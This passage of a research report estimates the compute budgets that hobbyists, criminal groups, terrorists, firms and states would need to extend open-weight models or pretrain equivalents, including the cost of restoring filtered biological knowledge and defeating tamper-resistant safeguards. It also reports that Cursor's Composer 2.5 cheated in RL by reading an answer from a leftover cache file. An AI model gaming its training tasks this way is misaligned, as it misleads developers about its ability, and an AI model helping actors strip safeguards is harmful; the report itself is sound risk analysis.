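The study may also understate what an attacker could do. Wallace and colleagues used small training sets and simple software around the model, and did no continued pretraining. They acknowledge that putting the filtered biology text back might have achieved more than RL. But they also found that gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, even though OpenAI had roughly halved the biological text in several of gpt-oss's pretraining datasets and made no such reduction for o4-mini. If twice as much text made no visible difference, a modest amount of extra text might not either. However,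 O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly all of the biological text, which is very different from halving it.

OpenAI concluded that the release would add little to the risk from existing open models, which contributed to its decision to publish the weights. The comparison with other open models favours gpt-oss, because only gpt-oss had the extra training. The same training on DeepSeek's or Moonshot's models might have closed the gap or reversed it.

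### Composer: three to six times the base model's compute

Cursor's Composer 2 model, released in March 2026, is based on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports that Cursor did not mention this at first and acknowledged it after Moonshot's employees examined the model. Willison (2026) reproduces Moonshot's public reply, in which the company describes Cursor's work as continued pretraining and "high-compute RL".

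Cursor's Lee Robinson then disclosed that about a quarter of the compute came from the base model, but reports differ on what it was a quarter of. Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog, quotes him as referring to "the compute spent on the final model", while The Decoder reports that a quarter of the pretraining came from the base.

The first version is more plausible. Epoch AI's estimate of 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Kimi K2.5, which has 32 billion active parameters, implies about 30 trillion tokens. If that were only a quarter of the pretraining, Cursor would have needed another 90 trillion tokens, mostly code, which is two and a half times as much text as Alibaba used to pretrain Qwen3. If the quarter refers to all compute, RL can account for much of the rest, and r is 3. Cursor hasn't published the split between continued pretraining and RL. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer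 2, described the continued pretraining as "almost sort of pre-training scale" in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*.

Composer 2.5 started from the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint and had still more training. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* puts additional training and RL at 85% of the model's compute, which gives r = 0.85 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 5.7. BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* describes a chart that divides the other 15% equally between Kimi K2.5 and its predecessor, Kimi K2. The equal split fits the token counts, since Digital Applied gives 15.5 trillion for Kimi K2, about half of the 30 trillion that Epoch AI's estimate implies for both stages. The 15% may include some fine-tuning or RL by Moonshot, which would make the ratio to pretraining alone higher than 5.7.

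#### What it probably cost

Cursor has not published a cost, but the ratios allow a rough estimate. At $2 per H100-hour and 30% utilisation, repeating Kimi K2.5's compute would cost $11 million.

| | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute ratio | 3 | 5.7 |
| Added training compute | 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Cost at 30% utilisation | $33 million | $62 million |
| Cost at 10% utilisation | $98 million | $185 million |

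The bottom row assumes that all the work was as inefficient as typical RL, which is too pessimistic. Cursor also used newer chips and low-precision arithmetic, which should have lowered the cost. But the estimate leaves out data, staff and failed experiments, and it relies on Epoch AI's uncertain figure for the base model.

Two comparisons suggest the estimate is about the right size. Cassano said Cursor has tens of thousands of GPUs. By the same method, 10,000 Nvidia B300s would take about a month for Composer 2's added training, which fits between the base model's release in January and Composer 2's in March. In a post on X, *cursor is at frontier scale, both in terms of performance and compute*, elie (2026) estimated that Composer 2.5's budget could pretrain a model with 200 billion active parameters on 56 trillion tokens. That would take 6.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than twice the 3.9 × 10²⁵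 that the figures above give for Composer 2.5 and its base together.

Composer 2.5's total training compute is close to what Meta used to pretrain Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. Its compute ratio is so high partly because Kimi K2.5 took little compute to pretrain.

#### What it gained

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) compares Composer 2 with its base model on three tests. Terminal-Bench tests tasks in a command-line terminal, SWE-bench Multilingual tests fixing real software bugs in several programming languages, and CursorBench uses requests from Cursor's engineers. The figures in brackets are Moonshot's own scores for Kimi K2.5.

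| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 (50.8) | 61.7 | 69.3 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 (73.0) | 73.7 | 79.8 |
| CursorBench-3 | 36.0 | 61.3 | |
| CursorBench 3.1, with harder tasks | | 52.2 | 63.2 |

Composer 2 gained most on CursorBench, where it beat Kimi K2.5 by 25 points. On SWE-bench Multilingual, it beat the score Moonshot reported for Kimi K2.5 by less than a point, and Cursor calls the two models' performance similar. One explanation for the difference is that CursorBench tasks are closer to what Cursor trained for, since they typically require changes to 181 lines of code, against 7–10 in the public tests, and have shorter, vaguer instructions. CursorBench is also private, and Cursor trained the model in the same software environment that it used for testing, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with Cursor's tools.

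Composer 2.5 also did well on an independent index of coding ability. It scored 63, behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 at 67 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 65, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* in the newsletter *The Batch*. Kimi K2.5 was well behind that generation's leaders in Cursor's tests, so the added training closed most of a large gap in coding.

Composer's abilities outside programming are unclear. Cassano compared a model's weights to a storage drive with limited space and said that Cursor wanted to use all of it for software engineering. According to The Decoder, Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger said that Composer 2 wouldn't help with taxes or be able to write poems. Cursor was clearly willing to give up general ability, but neither remark is a measurement of it.

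### How returns fall as training continues

According to the technical report, Cursor tracked the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, on the company's own code during continued pretraining. The loss fell log-linearly throughout the run, meaning that each further drop of about the same size required doubling the total training.

To test whether a lower loss leads to better performance, Cursor gave a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, three different amounts of continued pretraining, then put each version through the same RL. The versions with lower loss earned higher RL scores. The test covered only three versions of one model, but Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, draws the general conclusion that reducing pretraining loss improves later RL. In Cassano's explanation, continued pretraining teaches the model libraries and common code patterns, and RL then teaches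 it to use them correctly.

Cursor reports that Composer 2's success rate on a single attempt and the share of problems it solved when given many attempts both rose throughout RL training. This is evidence against the argument that RL can only reinforce what a model already does, since that would raise only the first measure. The model therefore learned to solve some problems that it had very rarely or never solved before. Continued pretraining had prepared it for this, so the finding may not apply to RL alone.

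Cursor also ran short of suitable problems for RL. As Composer 2.5 improved, it began to solve most of its training tasks, so Cursor had to create harder ones and eventually used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. The model also learned to cheat. When asked to rebuild a deleted function, it recovered part of the answer from a leftover cache file. An actor with enough chips would therefore still need people who can write new tasks and notice when the model is cheating.

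#### Scaling laws for continued pretraining

Researchers have tried to predict these returns with formulas. According to the review in *The interplay between domain specialization and model size* (2025), a 2021 study of text models that learned to program found that the benefit of pretraining followed a power law, in which each doubling of one quantity multiplies another by a fixed factor. By 2024, researchers had similar laws for the best mixture of general and specialised text, including one called D-CPT. These laws treated the amount of pretraining as fixed, so they could not show how longer pretraining changes the results of later training.

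Goffinet, Bergsma and colleagues (2025), in *PTPP-Aware Adaptation Scaling Laws*, added that variable. They took models pretrained on English and Arabic, with between 241 million and 8.1 billion parameters, and taught them French. Their most accurate formula for the loss is:

L = E + A/N^α + B·m^ν/D^b + C/(m + ε)^γ + F/T^η

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of new tokens. T is the number of original pretraining tokens per parameter, and m is the share of old text mixed with the new to stop the model forgetting what it knew. The other letters are constants the researchers fitted to their results, except for b, which depends on T. Pretraining can therefore change both the loss the model starts from and how quickly new text lowers that loss.

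Only the third term shrinks as the actor adds more tokens. The others set a minimum loss, which depends partly on the model's size (A/N^α) and partly on how long its developer pretrained it (F/T^η). This minimum acts as something like a base-model ceiling, since under the formula a small or briefly pretrained model would never reach the loss of a better one, however many French tokens the actor added.

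The evidence for the pretraining floor, the part of the formula that depends on pretraining, is weak. Goffinet and colleagues fitted the formula to models with 15 and 31 tokens per parameter, then predicted the results for models with 279. The average error was 0.7%, compared with 1.8% for a version without the floor and 3.4% for D-CPT. But when they added 20 measurements from the smallest model at 279 tokens per parameter, the error was 0.7% with the floor and 0.8% without it. The floor is also an extrapolation to unlimited training, which nobody can observe.

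The formula's practical prediction is less favourable to the ceiling hypothesis. The researchers asked how much training the largest model would need to reach a chosen loss in French while its English and Arabic got no more than 2% worse. The answer was 8.9 new tokens per parameter, about a third of them old text. The model had seen 279 per parameter in pretraining, so:

r = 8.9 ÷ 279 ≈ 3.2%

This is about 72 billion tokens and would cost around $6,600, which a keen hobbyist could afford. But French has a lot in common with English, and a lower loss on French text doesn't guarantee that a model will work better in French. A technical field with little published text could be much harder.

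The effect of added training also depends on how much the base model already knows about the new field. *Predictable Scaling Laws of Optimal Hyperparameters for LLM Continued Pre-training* (2026) expresses this knowledge as "Equivalent Compute", an amount of training compute. This amount is small for a field that the base model barely covers, so even a low compute ratio can increase it a lot. The same method predicts good training settings in advance, which cut the work of searching for them by up to 92% on models of up to 8 billion parameters. An actor who used it would waste less of a small budget on trial runs.

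*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), however, finds that models can become less adaptable as pretraining continues, and its theoretical analysis suggests that the effect is worst when the new task is unlike the original one. This may affect the small models on which weak actors can reach their highest compute ratios. Qwen3-8B was pretrained on about 4,500 tokens per parameter, 16 times the highest value that Goffinet and colleagues tested. A hobbyist who reaches a given ratio on such a model may get less from it than from the same ratio on a model with a shorter pretraining run.

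### A ceiling, diminishing returns or narrow gains

The costs below use $2 per chip-hour, except that Deep Ignorance's figure is a rounded estimate for its newer chips.

| Case | Compute ratio | Compute cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puri's simulated campaigns | 0 | No training | Nearly all feasible on consumer-grade hardware |
| Deep Ignorance | 0.055% | About $100 | Filtered knowledge mostly not restored |
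| French, predicted by Goffinet and colleagues | 3.2% | $6,600 | Target loss reached with little forgetting |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.5% of chip time | $294,000 | Large gains in mathematics |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | At least 22% | At least $1.2 million | About level with GPT-5, by DeepSeek's account |
| gpt-oss, tuned by OpenAI | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Gains in biology, almost none in cybersecurity |
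| Composer 2 | 300% | About $33 million | Large gains in Cursor's own test, smaller ones in public tests |
| Composer 2.5 | 570% | About $62 million | Close to the best coding models |

A general ceiling below 1%, or even below 10%, is hard to reconcile with R1, whose added training cost about a twentieth as much as V3's pretraining and more than quadrupled a score. The hypothesis fits this evidence better if it applies only to missing knowledge. RL improved R1's use of mathematics that V3's base model had already read about, whereas the filtered models in Deep Ignorance had almost no such knowledge to draw out. However, a user can supply some of the missing knowledge in the prompt, which weakens even this narrower version.

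Cursor's results with Composer suggest that OpenAI's gpt-oss experiment may have reached the limit of its 264 practice cybersecurity challenges well before it reached any limit of the base model. Wallace and colleagues attributed most of the failures to poor time management and tool use. Cursor trained Kimi K2.5 on similar skills, with far more tasks and probably far more compute, and its Terminal-Bench score rose by 22 points over two versions.

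Most of the evidence fits diminishing returns better than a sudden change in capability. If the log-linear pattern holds for other models, each tenfold increase in budget reduces loss by about the same amount. A criminal group with $10 million would be only about one such step ahead of a group with $1 million. What an actor can do would then change gradually as its budget grew, without a jump at the 1% or 100% line.

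Composer's scores show no sign that this slope is levelling off. The first 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP of added training quadrupled the model's total training compute and raised its Terminal-Bench score by 14.4 points, or about 7 points per doubling. The next 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP increased the total by two thirds and raised the score by another 7.6 points, or about 10 per doubling. Cursor improved its methods between the two versions, which probably explains part of the rise in gain per doubling.

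Cursor may still have found its base model limiting. Composer 2 is probably smaller than rival models of similar ability, according to its technical report, and added training cannot remove the limit set by a model's size. Cursor is now training a much larger model from scratch with ten times the total compute. But it also had commercial reasons to stop depending on Moonshot, so this decision is only weak evidence that the base model limited what added training could achieve.

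The gains were narrow in every case where someone measured them closely. This matters less to a malicious actor than to most companies, because the actor may need only one ability. But it becomes an obstacle when that ability depends on many others, as hacking depended on planning and tool use in OpenAI's tests. The actor then has to pay for broader training or wait for a base model that already has those skills.

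None of this work tests the most important case for the ceiling hypothesis. Deep Ignorance removed knowledge but tried to restore it with only 0.055% of pretraining compute, while DeepSeek and Cursor used much higher ratios on subjects their base models already knew well. An experiment that used between 1% and 100% of pretraining compute to restore filtered knowledge would show whether the gap lasts against terrorist groups, criminal gangs and firms, whose budgets mostly fall in that range.

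## Who could train an equivalent model from scratch

An actor who can't add a missing ability to an existing model could try to pretrain a new one. A run like DeepSeek-V3's would cost about $6.2 million on rented H100s, which the richest criminal groups could pay. But that price covers only a successful final training run, the one that produces the released model. The whole programme would more likely cost between $20 million and $65 million, and it would need staff, data and a large block of chips that many actors with enough money would struggle to get.

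### The final run and the research before it

Before a final run, a developer tests ideas at smaller scales, generates synthetic training data and trains models it never releases. Denain and Wu estimated how much of this work three companies did for each dollar they spent on final runs.

| Company | Period of spending | Research and development compute | Share spent on final runs | Final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
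| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |

MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their total compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu then estimated the cost of the final training runs. They took the training compute of each company's released models from Epoch AI's database and converted it into dollars using assumed ranges for chip prices and utilisation. Companies pay for a model's compute some months before its release, so Denain and Wu matched each period of spending with the models released one quarter later. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values drawn from the ranges.

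The error bars are wide, mainly because the companies don't publish the training compute of every model. For Hailuo 02, MiniMax's video generator, the estimated cost of the final run ranges from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4–23.5%. That figure is a lower bound because Denain and Wu removed Hailuo from the final runs but could not remove the research behind it from the total. Z.ai's share could be too high because the company reported only what it paid outside suppliers, not the cost of its own hardware.

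OpenAI's total is less certain than the Chinese companies' totals. Epoch AI took it from press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection. The reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute, but OpenAI's accounts spread the research cost over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and counted $2 billion. If OpenAI had spread the cost over three years, the total would be $6 billion and the share for final runs would fall to 8%. The estimate for GPT-4.5, probably the most expensive of the models, assumes 40,000–100,000 H100s running for 90–165 days at $1.50–3.00 an hour. This gives a range from $130 million, using all the low values, to $1.2 billion, using all the high ones.

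The shares also measure spending, not FLOP. Experiments leave chips idle more often than a final run does, so final runs account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending. None of these problems makes it likely that final runs took up most of the budget at any of the three companies.

### Applying the shares to a single model

Dividing the cost of a final run by these shares gives a rough cost for the whole programme. The table uses the earlier assumptions of $2 per H100-hour and 30% utilisation.

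| Model to match | Final run | Programme at MiniMax's share | Programme at Z.ai's share | Programme at OpenAI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | $6.2 million | $27 million | $50 million | $65 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | $18 million | $80 million | $150 million | $190 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B | $71 million | $310 million | $580 million | $740 million |

With the 90% interval for MiniMax without Hailuo, the range for DeepSeek-V3 becomes $26 million to $97 million. All these figures cover only compute, not salaries or data.

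The method probably overstates the cost of copying one model. A company's research budget also covers work on its next models, other products and failed ideas. An actor who wanted only to reproduce DeepSeek-V3 could skip most of that. The Llama row also matters little in practice, because an actor who wants Llama's abilities would copy V3's cheaper design.

### Why a follower may pay less

DeepSeek published V3's design and much of its training method, so a follower can read how it was done. A follower also knows that the design works at full scale, so it doesn't have to pay for the experiments that established this.

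Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how much such advantages save. It considers whether companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute can keep up by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, or training on the outputs of the leaders' models.

A small academic team came fairly close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. The team's version used about half the compute and scored 80.3% on a standard measure, against AlphaFold 2's 90.2%. Similarly, after OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, several other developers produced their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-R1, one of these models, took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, including its base model, and speculatively guesses that o1 took ten times as much.

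Epoch AI still doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold gap. The leaders also learn from their followers, and they keep improving while a follower's run is under way. MiniMax and Z.ai could both draw on the leaders' published work, yet they used most of their compute for things other than final runs. A company behind the frontier should need fewer experiments and so use a larger share of its compute for final runs. Denain and Wu found little evidence of this in their data. MiniMax fits the prediction, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to settle the matter.

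These objections apply less to a threat actor. MiniMax and Z.ai are competing with companies that keep improving their models, whereas a threat actor trying to match DeepSeek-V3 has a fixed target. Such an actor also doesn't care whether DeepSeek learns from them in return, or whether the training run takes three months or nine. The discount for copying an old model should therefore be larger than the one Epoch AI was looking for, although nobody has measured it.

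Training on a stronger model's outputs, called distillation, probably saves the most compute. Epoch AI's evidence includes Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it contributed at most a factor of six. Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold, and that the savings can be much larger for a narrow set of skills. Distillation also takes little text. DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens to distill R1 into smaller models.

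The student model still has to be large enough to hold what it learns. R1 scores 71.5% on the GPQA science questions, a distilled version with 32 billion parameters scores 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scores 33.8%. Distilled models also tend to be weaker at recalling facts than their benchmark scores suggest. Distillation is even less useful to an actor who is pretraining a model to recover filtered knowledge, because a teacher model can't pass on knowledge that its developer filtered out of the training data.

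### What one newcomer paid

Few newcomers publish the full cost of a large model. One that has is Arcee AI, a San Francisco start-up that used to customise other companies' models and owned no large cluster. In January 2026 it released Trinity Large, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active. Interconnects' *Arcee AI goes all in on open models*, an interview in a newsletter about language models, reproduces the company's statement that it spent $20 million over six months on four models, including compute, salaries, data, storage and operations. (VentureBeat's *Arcee's new open source Trinity Large Thinking is the rare powerful U.S.-made* assigns the whole $20 million to a single 33-day run, which conflicts with the company's own account.)

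The model card, Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Preview*, lists 17 trillion training tokens and 2,048 Nvidia B300s. The formula for mixture-of-experts models gives the pretraining compute:

6 × (13 × 10⁹) × (17 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is 40% of DeepSeek-V3's. In the interview, Arcee's chief technology officer, Lucas Atkins, reports scores of 75 on GPQA and 82 on MMLU-Pro for a version still in training. DeepSeek reported 59.1 and 75.9 for V3 a year earlier. Arcee's scores are its own results after some RL, so the base models may be closer than the scores suggest. Even so, a small firm seems to have matched V3 on its first attempt at this scale.

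The run was inefficient. If all 2,048 chips ran for the 33 days VentureBeat reported, they provided 1.6 million B300-hours, and the company got about 10% of their 16-bit peak. At the B300's rental price in autumn 2025, about $4.55 an hour, those hours would have cost $7.4 million. The same number of operations would have cost $2.5 million at 30% utilisation on H100s rented at $2 an hour. Part of the difference may arise because Trinity activates an unusually small share of its parameters for each token, which makes it harder to keep the chips busy. But another newcomer should expect similarly low utilisation. If a first attempt at V3 also ran at 10%, it would cost about $19 million instead of $6.2 million.

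On these figures, the final run took a little over a third of Arcee's total spending. That is a larger share than at any of the three companies Denain and Wu examined, even though Arcee's total includes salaries and data. This supports the idea that a follower with one clear goal can manage with less research.

The company's $20 million and the $65 million from OpenAI's share are reasonable lower and upper estimates for the cost of a programme to match DeepSeek-V3, or roughly three to ten times the cost of the pretraining run alone. An actor whose budget equals V3's pretraining cost has a compute ratio of 100%, but is still far from being able to pretrain an equivalent model.

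### What money has to buy besides compute

#### People who have done it before

Arcee had 30 employees by June 2026, 14 of them in research, according to AI Engineer's *Local Models*. The main difficulty for a criminal or terrorist organisation is recruiting 14 people with these skills when legitimate companies pay so well. Epoch AI puts a junior researcher's salary at about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Paying 14 people at the American rate would be easier than finding them, at about $2.5 million for six months.

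Experience matters because plans that seem sound often fail at scale. Arcee trained a 4.5-billion-parameter model and then a 26-billion one, mainly to find out what would go wrong before it paid for the large run. Atkins says that results from small experiments did not always hold at larger scale. The team spent about two months choosing a design and relied on other companies' published results where it could. It adopted a new training algorithm, Muon, partly because Moonshot had just used it successfully for Kimi, but avoided low-precision arithmetic because it was already trying too many new things. During a run, someone also has to decide in the middle of the night whether to restart a failing job or try to save it.

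#### Data

A pretraining run needs trillions of tokens of reasonably clean text. Arcee hired DatologyAI, a company that prepares training data, to supply it. DatologyAI reports that it assembled 12 trillion tokens from the web for Trinity Large and generated over 8 trillion synthetic ones, on clusters of up to 2,048 H100s. That is as many chips as DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. If DatologyAI bore part of this cost in return for the publicity, an actor without such a partner would pay more than the $20 million. A poorer actor could avoid much of this work by using public collections of web text, though the data would probably be of lower quality.

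#### A block of chips for months

Before 2025, Arcee did most of its work on 64 H100s. Even as a legitimate customer with money to spend, the company needed a long time to find a cluster of 2,048 B300s, and it trained its smaller models on 512 H200s while it waited.

An actor can use fewer chips by training for longer. At 30% utilisation, a run the size of V3's takes nine weeks on 2,048 H100s and about eight months on 512. On 135, the fewest that can hold the model during ordinary training, it takes two and a half years. A slower run costs the same in theory, but it leaves more time for the provider or the police to stop it, or for hardware to fail. By the end, the model may also be well behind those available to download.

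### Which actors could do it

The judgements below are for a model equal to DeepSeek-V3. The budgets cover compute for a single project, and the programme costs include some wages and data at the lower end.

| Actor tier | Compute budget | One run at $6.2 million | Whole programme at $20–65 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone hobbyist | $1,000 to $10,000 | No | No |
| Hobbyist community | $10,000 to $100,000 | No | No |
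| Terrorist group | $10,000 to $1 million | No | No |
| Criminal group | $100,000 to $10 million | Only the richest | Very unlikely |
| Well-funded firm | $1 million to $100 million | Most | Those in the upper half of the range |
| Sanctioned state | $10 million to $100 million | Yes, if it can get the chips | Probably, if it can get the chips |
| Large state | $100 million to $1 billion | Yes | Yes |

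No plausible error in the estimates would put an equivalent model within hobbyists' budgets. A community with $100,000 could not repeat even the pretraining of the 3.8-billion-parameter model in the European Commission's example, which would cost about $140,000. Ordinary terrorist groups also have far too little money. A modern Aum Shinrikyo could in theory pay for a model, but this would leave little of the $69 million budget for its whole weapons programme to spend on the weapons themselves.

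A leading criminal gang with $10 million could, in theory, pay for V3's training run. If the run failed more than about 60% of the way through, the gang would have too little money left to try again. If its engineers got only 10% utilisation, as Arcee apparently did, the money would run out about halfway through the first attempt. The gang would also have to rent hundreds or thousands of connected chips for months under a false identity, and recruit specialists who could earn as much legally. It would lose the resilience that criminal businesses get from being able to drop a server or a member and carry on elsewhere.

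The gang would also have little reason to try, because it could download an equivalent model for free. Some large fraud networks could come up with $20 million, but they have the same problems with recruitment and chips, and they too could download a model instead.

A firm with $20 million can do all of this openly. It can advertise jobs, lease a cluster, hire a data company and ask investors for more money when something breaks. Arcee had raised just under $50 million in total, according to VentureBeat, and spent almost half of it on this project. A spyware maker could do the same if it saw a market. A front company would give its backers some of these advantages, though not experience, and the more people it hired, the harder it would be to keep its secret.

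States don't need to persuade investors, and can order researchers to work on a project for years. Sanctioned states still have to obtain the chips, but large states have them and could even afford the $310–740 million for a programme on the scale of Llama 3.1 405B.

The best closed models would be much harder to match. OpenAI spent $5 billion on research compute in 2024, five times the top of the budget range for a large state. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that the company has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, including compute for serving its customers. A government would have to make AI a national priority to match that spending.

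### Whether a ceiling matters to an actor who can pretrain

An actor who pretrains their own model by repeating V3's run with the same compute, methods and data gets a model with the same limits as V3. They also spend at least $6.2 million to reproduce a model that DeepSeek gives away. The same money, spent on continued pretraining, would train the existing V3 on another 14.8 trillion tokens, as many as in its original run.

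To get past the ceiling, the actor needs more compute, better methods, or different data. More compute means a larger budget than the original developer's. DeepSeek used better methods to match Llama with less than a tenth of the compute, but an actor who only copies published methods can't count on doing the same.

Pretraining from scratch has a clear advantage over further training when the base model is too small. In most other cases, an actor who could afford to pretrain would do better to spend the whole budget improving the best available open-weight model. If there is a ceiling on how much further training can improve a model, it would still limit what this actor gets for the money.

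The exception is knowledge that the developer filtered out. An equivalent model is enough to recover it, as long as the training data include the missing subject. O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered baseline is direct evidence for this, since it was the same size as their filtered models but knew far more about the subject. Pretraining it took about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, or $43,000 under the usual assumptions. A hobbyist community could pay for that, although the model would be weak.

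*Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* argues more generally that no safeguard on an open-weight model, however hard to remove, can raise an attacker's costs above the cost of training the same model from scratch, because the attacker would do that instead. It estimates that the fine-tuning the filtered models withstood cost about $200, less than a hundredth of the $43,000. It adds that the real limit is plausibly much lower than the full training cost, because an attacker needs only the data relevant to the intended misuse, and most pretraining data isn't relevant.

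The text that O'Brien and colleagues filtered out is about 7.6% of the size of their training set. If one pass through that much text were enough to restore the knowledge, the cost would fall to roughly $3,300 for their model. The same percentage of V3's pretraining would cost about $470,000. Nobody has shown that one pass is enough, and learning a subject late may be harder than learning it alongside everything else.

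This uncertainty matters most for criminal groups and the richer terrorist groups. Many of them could pay to restore filtered knowledge to a model like V3 if doing so costs 7.6% of pretraining, but almost none could if it costs as much as pretraining from scratch. A well-funded firm or a state with chips could manage it at either cost.

An actor with a single aim also might not need a model equal to V3. The same article puts the training cost of Evo2, a 40-billion-parameter model that predicts DNA sequences instead of text, at about $10 million. Evo2 can't hold a conversation or plan a project, but for an actor who needs only a specialised model, the cost of a general one may be the wrong comparison.

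### Which budgets a defence should aim for

Researchers who design defences against harmful fine-tuning have to decide how large an attack those defences should withstand. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati, 2024) defines a successful defence in terms of the attacker's training budget. Domenic Rosati, an AI safety researcher at Dalhousie University, later discussed the size of that budget with another user on the online forum LessWrong.

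The other user objected that Rosati's tests used only 10,000 training examples, a tiny attack compared with pretraining. The user argued that the open-source community could spend $1 million or much more to remove a model's safeguards, and that a defence against China or a large terrorist group should withstand attacks costing 1–10% as much as training the model from scratch. The user had thought about defending against attackers on that scale and saw no promising approach.

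Rosati, who posts as domenicrosati, agreed that the tests were small and that such defences would do nothing against groups able to train from scratch, but thought a defence would be valuable against attackers with any smaller budget. He also described a future in which a leading model costs billions or even trillions of dollars to train and governments can detect anyone trying to do so. A defence that held against budgets just short of that cost would then force attackers to train their own model, which governments could detect.

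The other user's percentages fit some models better than others. For DeepSeek-V3, 1–10% of the final run's cost is $62,000 to $620,000, which is less than the $1 million the user assigned to the open-source community and far less than China could spend. For a model whose final run cost $1 billion, the same percentages would give $10 million to $100 million, the estimated range for a sanctioned state. No open-weight model with a known or estimated training cost comes close to $1 billion.

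The evidence so far supports the pessimist on what is technically possible. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models are among the most resistant anyone has tested, but they were tested only far below the 1–10% range. Rosati has the better argument on the value of a partial defence. A safeguard on V3 that held up to the full cost of pretraining would stop nearly every hobbyist, terrorist group and criminal gang, though it would do little against a state. The two positions are compatible, because a defence can be well worth having even if researchers don't know how to build it.

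## How the ratios change after a model is released

DeepSeek-V3's pretraining took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That figure is fixed, but what an actor can do with a given sum of money changes over time. Better chips can provide more FLOP per dollar, and better training methods get more out of each FLOP. Developers also keep publishing stronger base models, which an actor can download for free. However, newer models tend to take more compute to pretrain, so the same budget covers a smaller fraction of their pretraining compute.

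### Chips

Chip performance per dollar of purchase price has improved quickly. Epoch AI compares Nvidia's P100, from 2016, with its recent GB300, which costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation but has roughly 200 times the performance. A dollar now buys about 37 times as much performance, an improvement of around 50% a year over nine years. An actor who got the full benefit of that improvement for two years could buy 2.25 times as much compute with the same budget. $1 million would then buy 36% of V3's pretraining compute, up from 16%.

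Actors who rent chips haven't had this benefit. H100 rents rose 35% between January and October 2026, so a dollar bought about a quarter less time on the same chip. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than in January, according to Asianet Newsable. Newer chips don't help either. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reported B300 prices as high as $10.85 an hour in late November, about four times the H100's mid-October price for little more than twice its speed.

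Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) leaves out electricity, cooling and infrastructure, which rents have to cover along with the purchase price. Rents also depend on demand. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz found that they were 9–143% higher than they would be if chips lost value steadily over six years. The cloud provider Nebius raised its H100 price by 17% and its B300 price by 21% on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, but demand apparently grew faster. If demand fell, renters could get several years of hardware improvement at once.

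States and large firms that buy their own chips benefit more directly when chips improve. Hobbyists and criminals mostly rent, so they can't count on better chips to raise their compute ratio within a year or two.

### Why estimates of better training methods differ

Better methods and data reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Published estimates of this reduction range from about 3 to 60 times a year, partly because they measure different things. At 3 times a year, matching last year's model takes a third of the compute.

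The lowest of these comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected over 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023 on how well each predicted standard collections of text. They then treated each year of progress as if developers had used a larger model and more data:

N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

N is the number of parameters, D the amount of data, Y the year and Y₀ a reference year. Compute is proportional to N × D, so effective compute grows at the rate a + b. The compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. This means it fell by a factor of 2.8 a year, which people usually round to 3. The estimate covers only pretraining, not improvements in fine-tuning and RL.

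*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses benchmark scores instead of text prediction. It combines many benchmarks into one capability score, C, and relates this to training compute, F:

C = k × ln F + b

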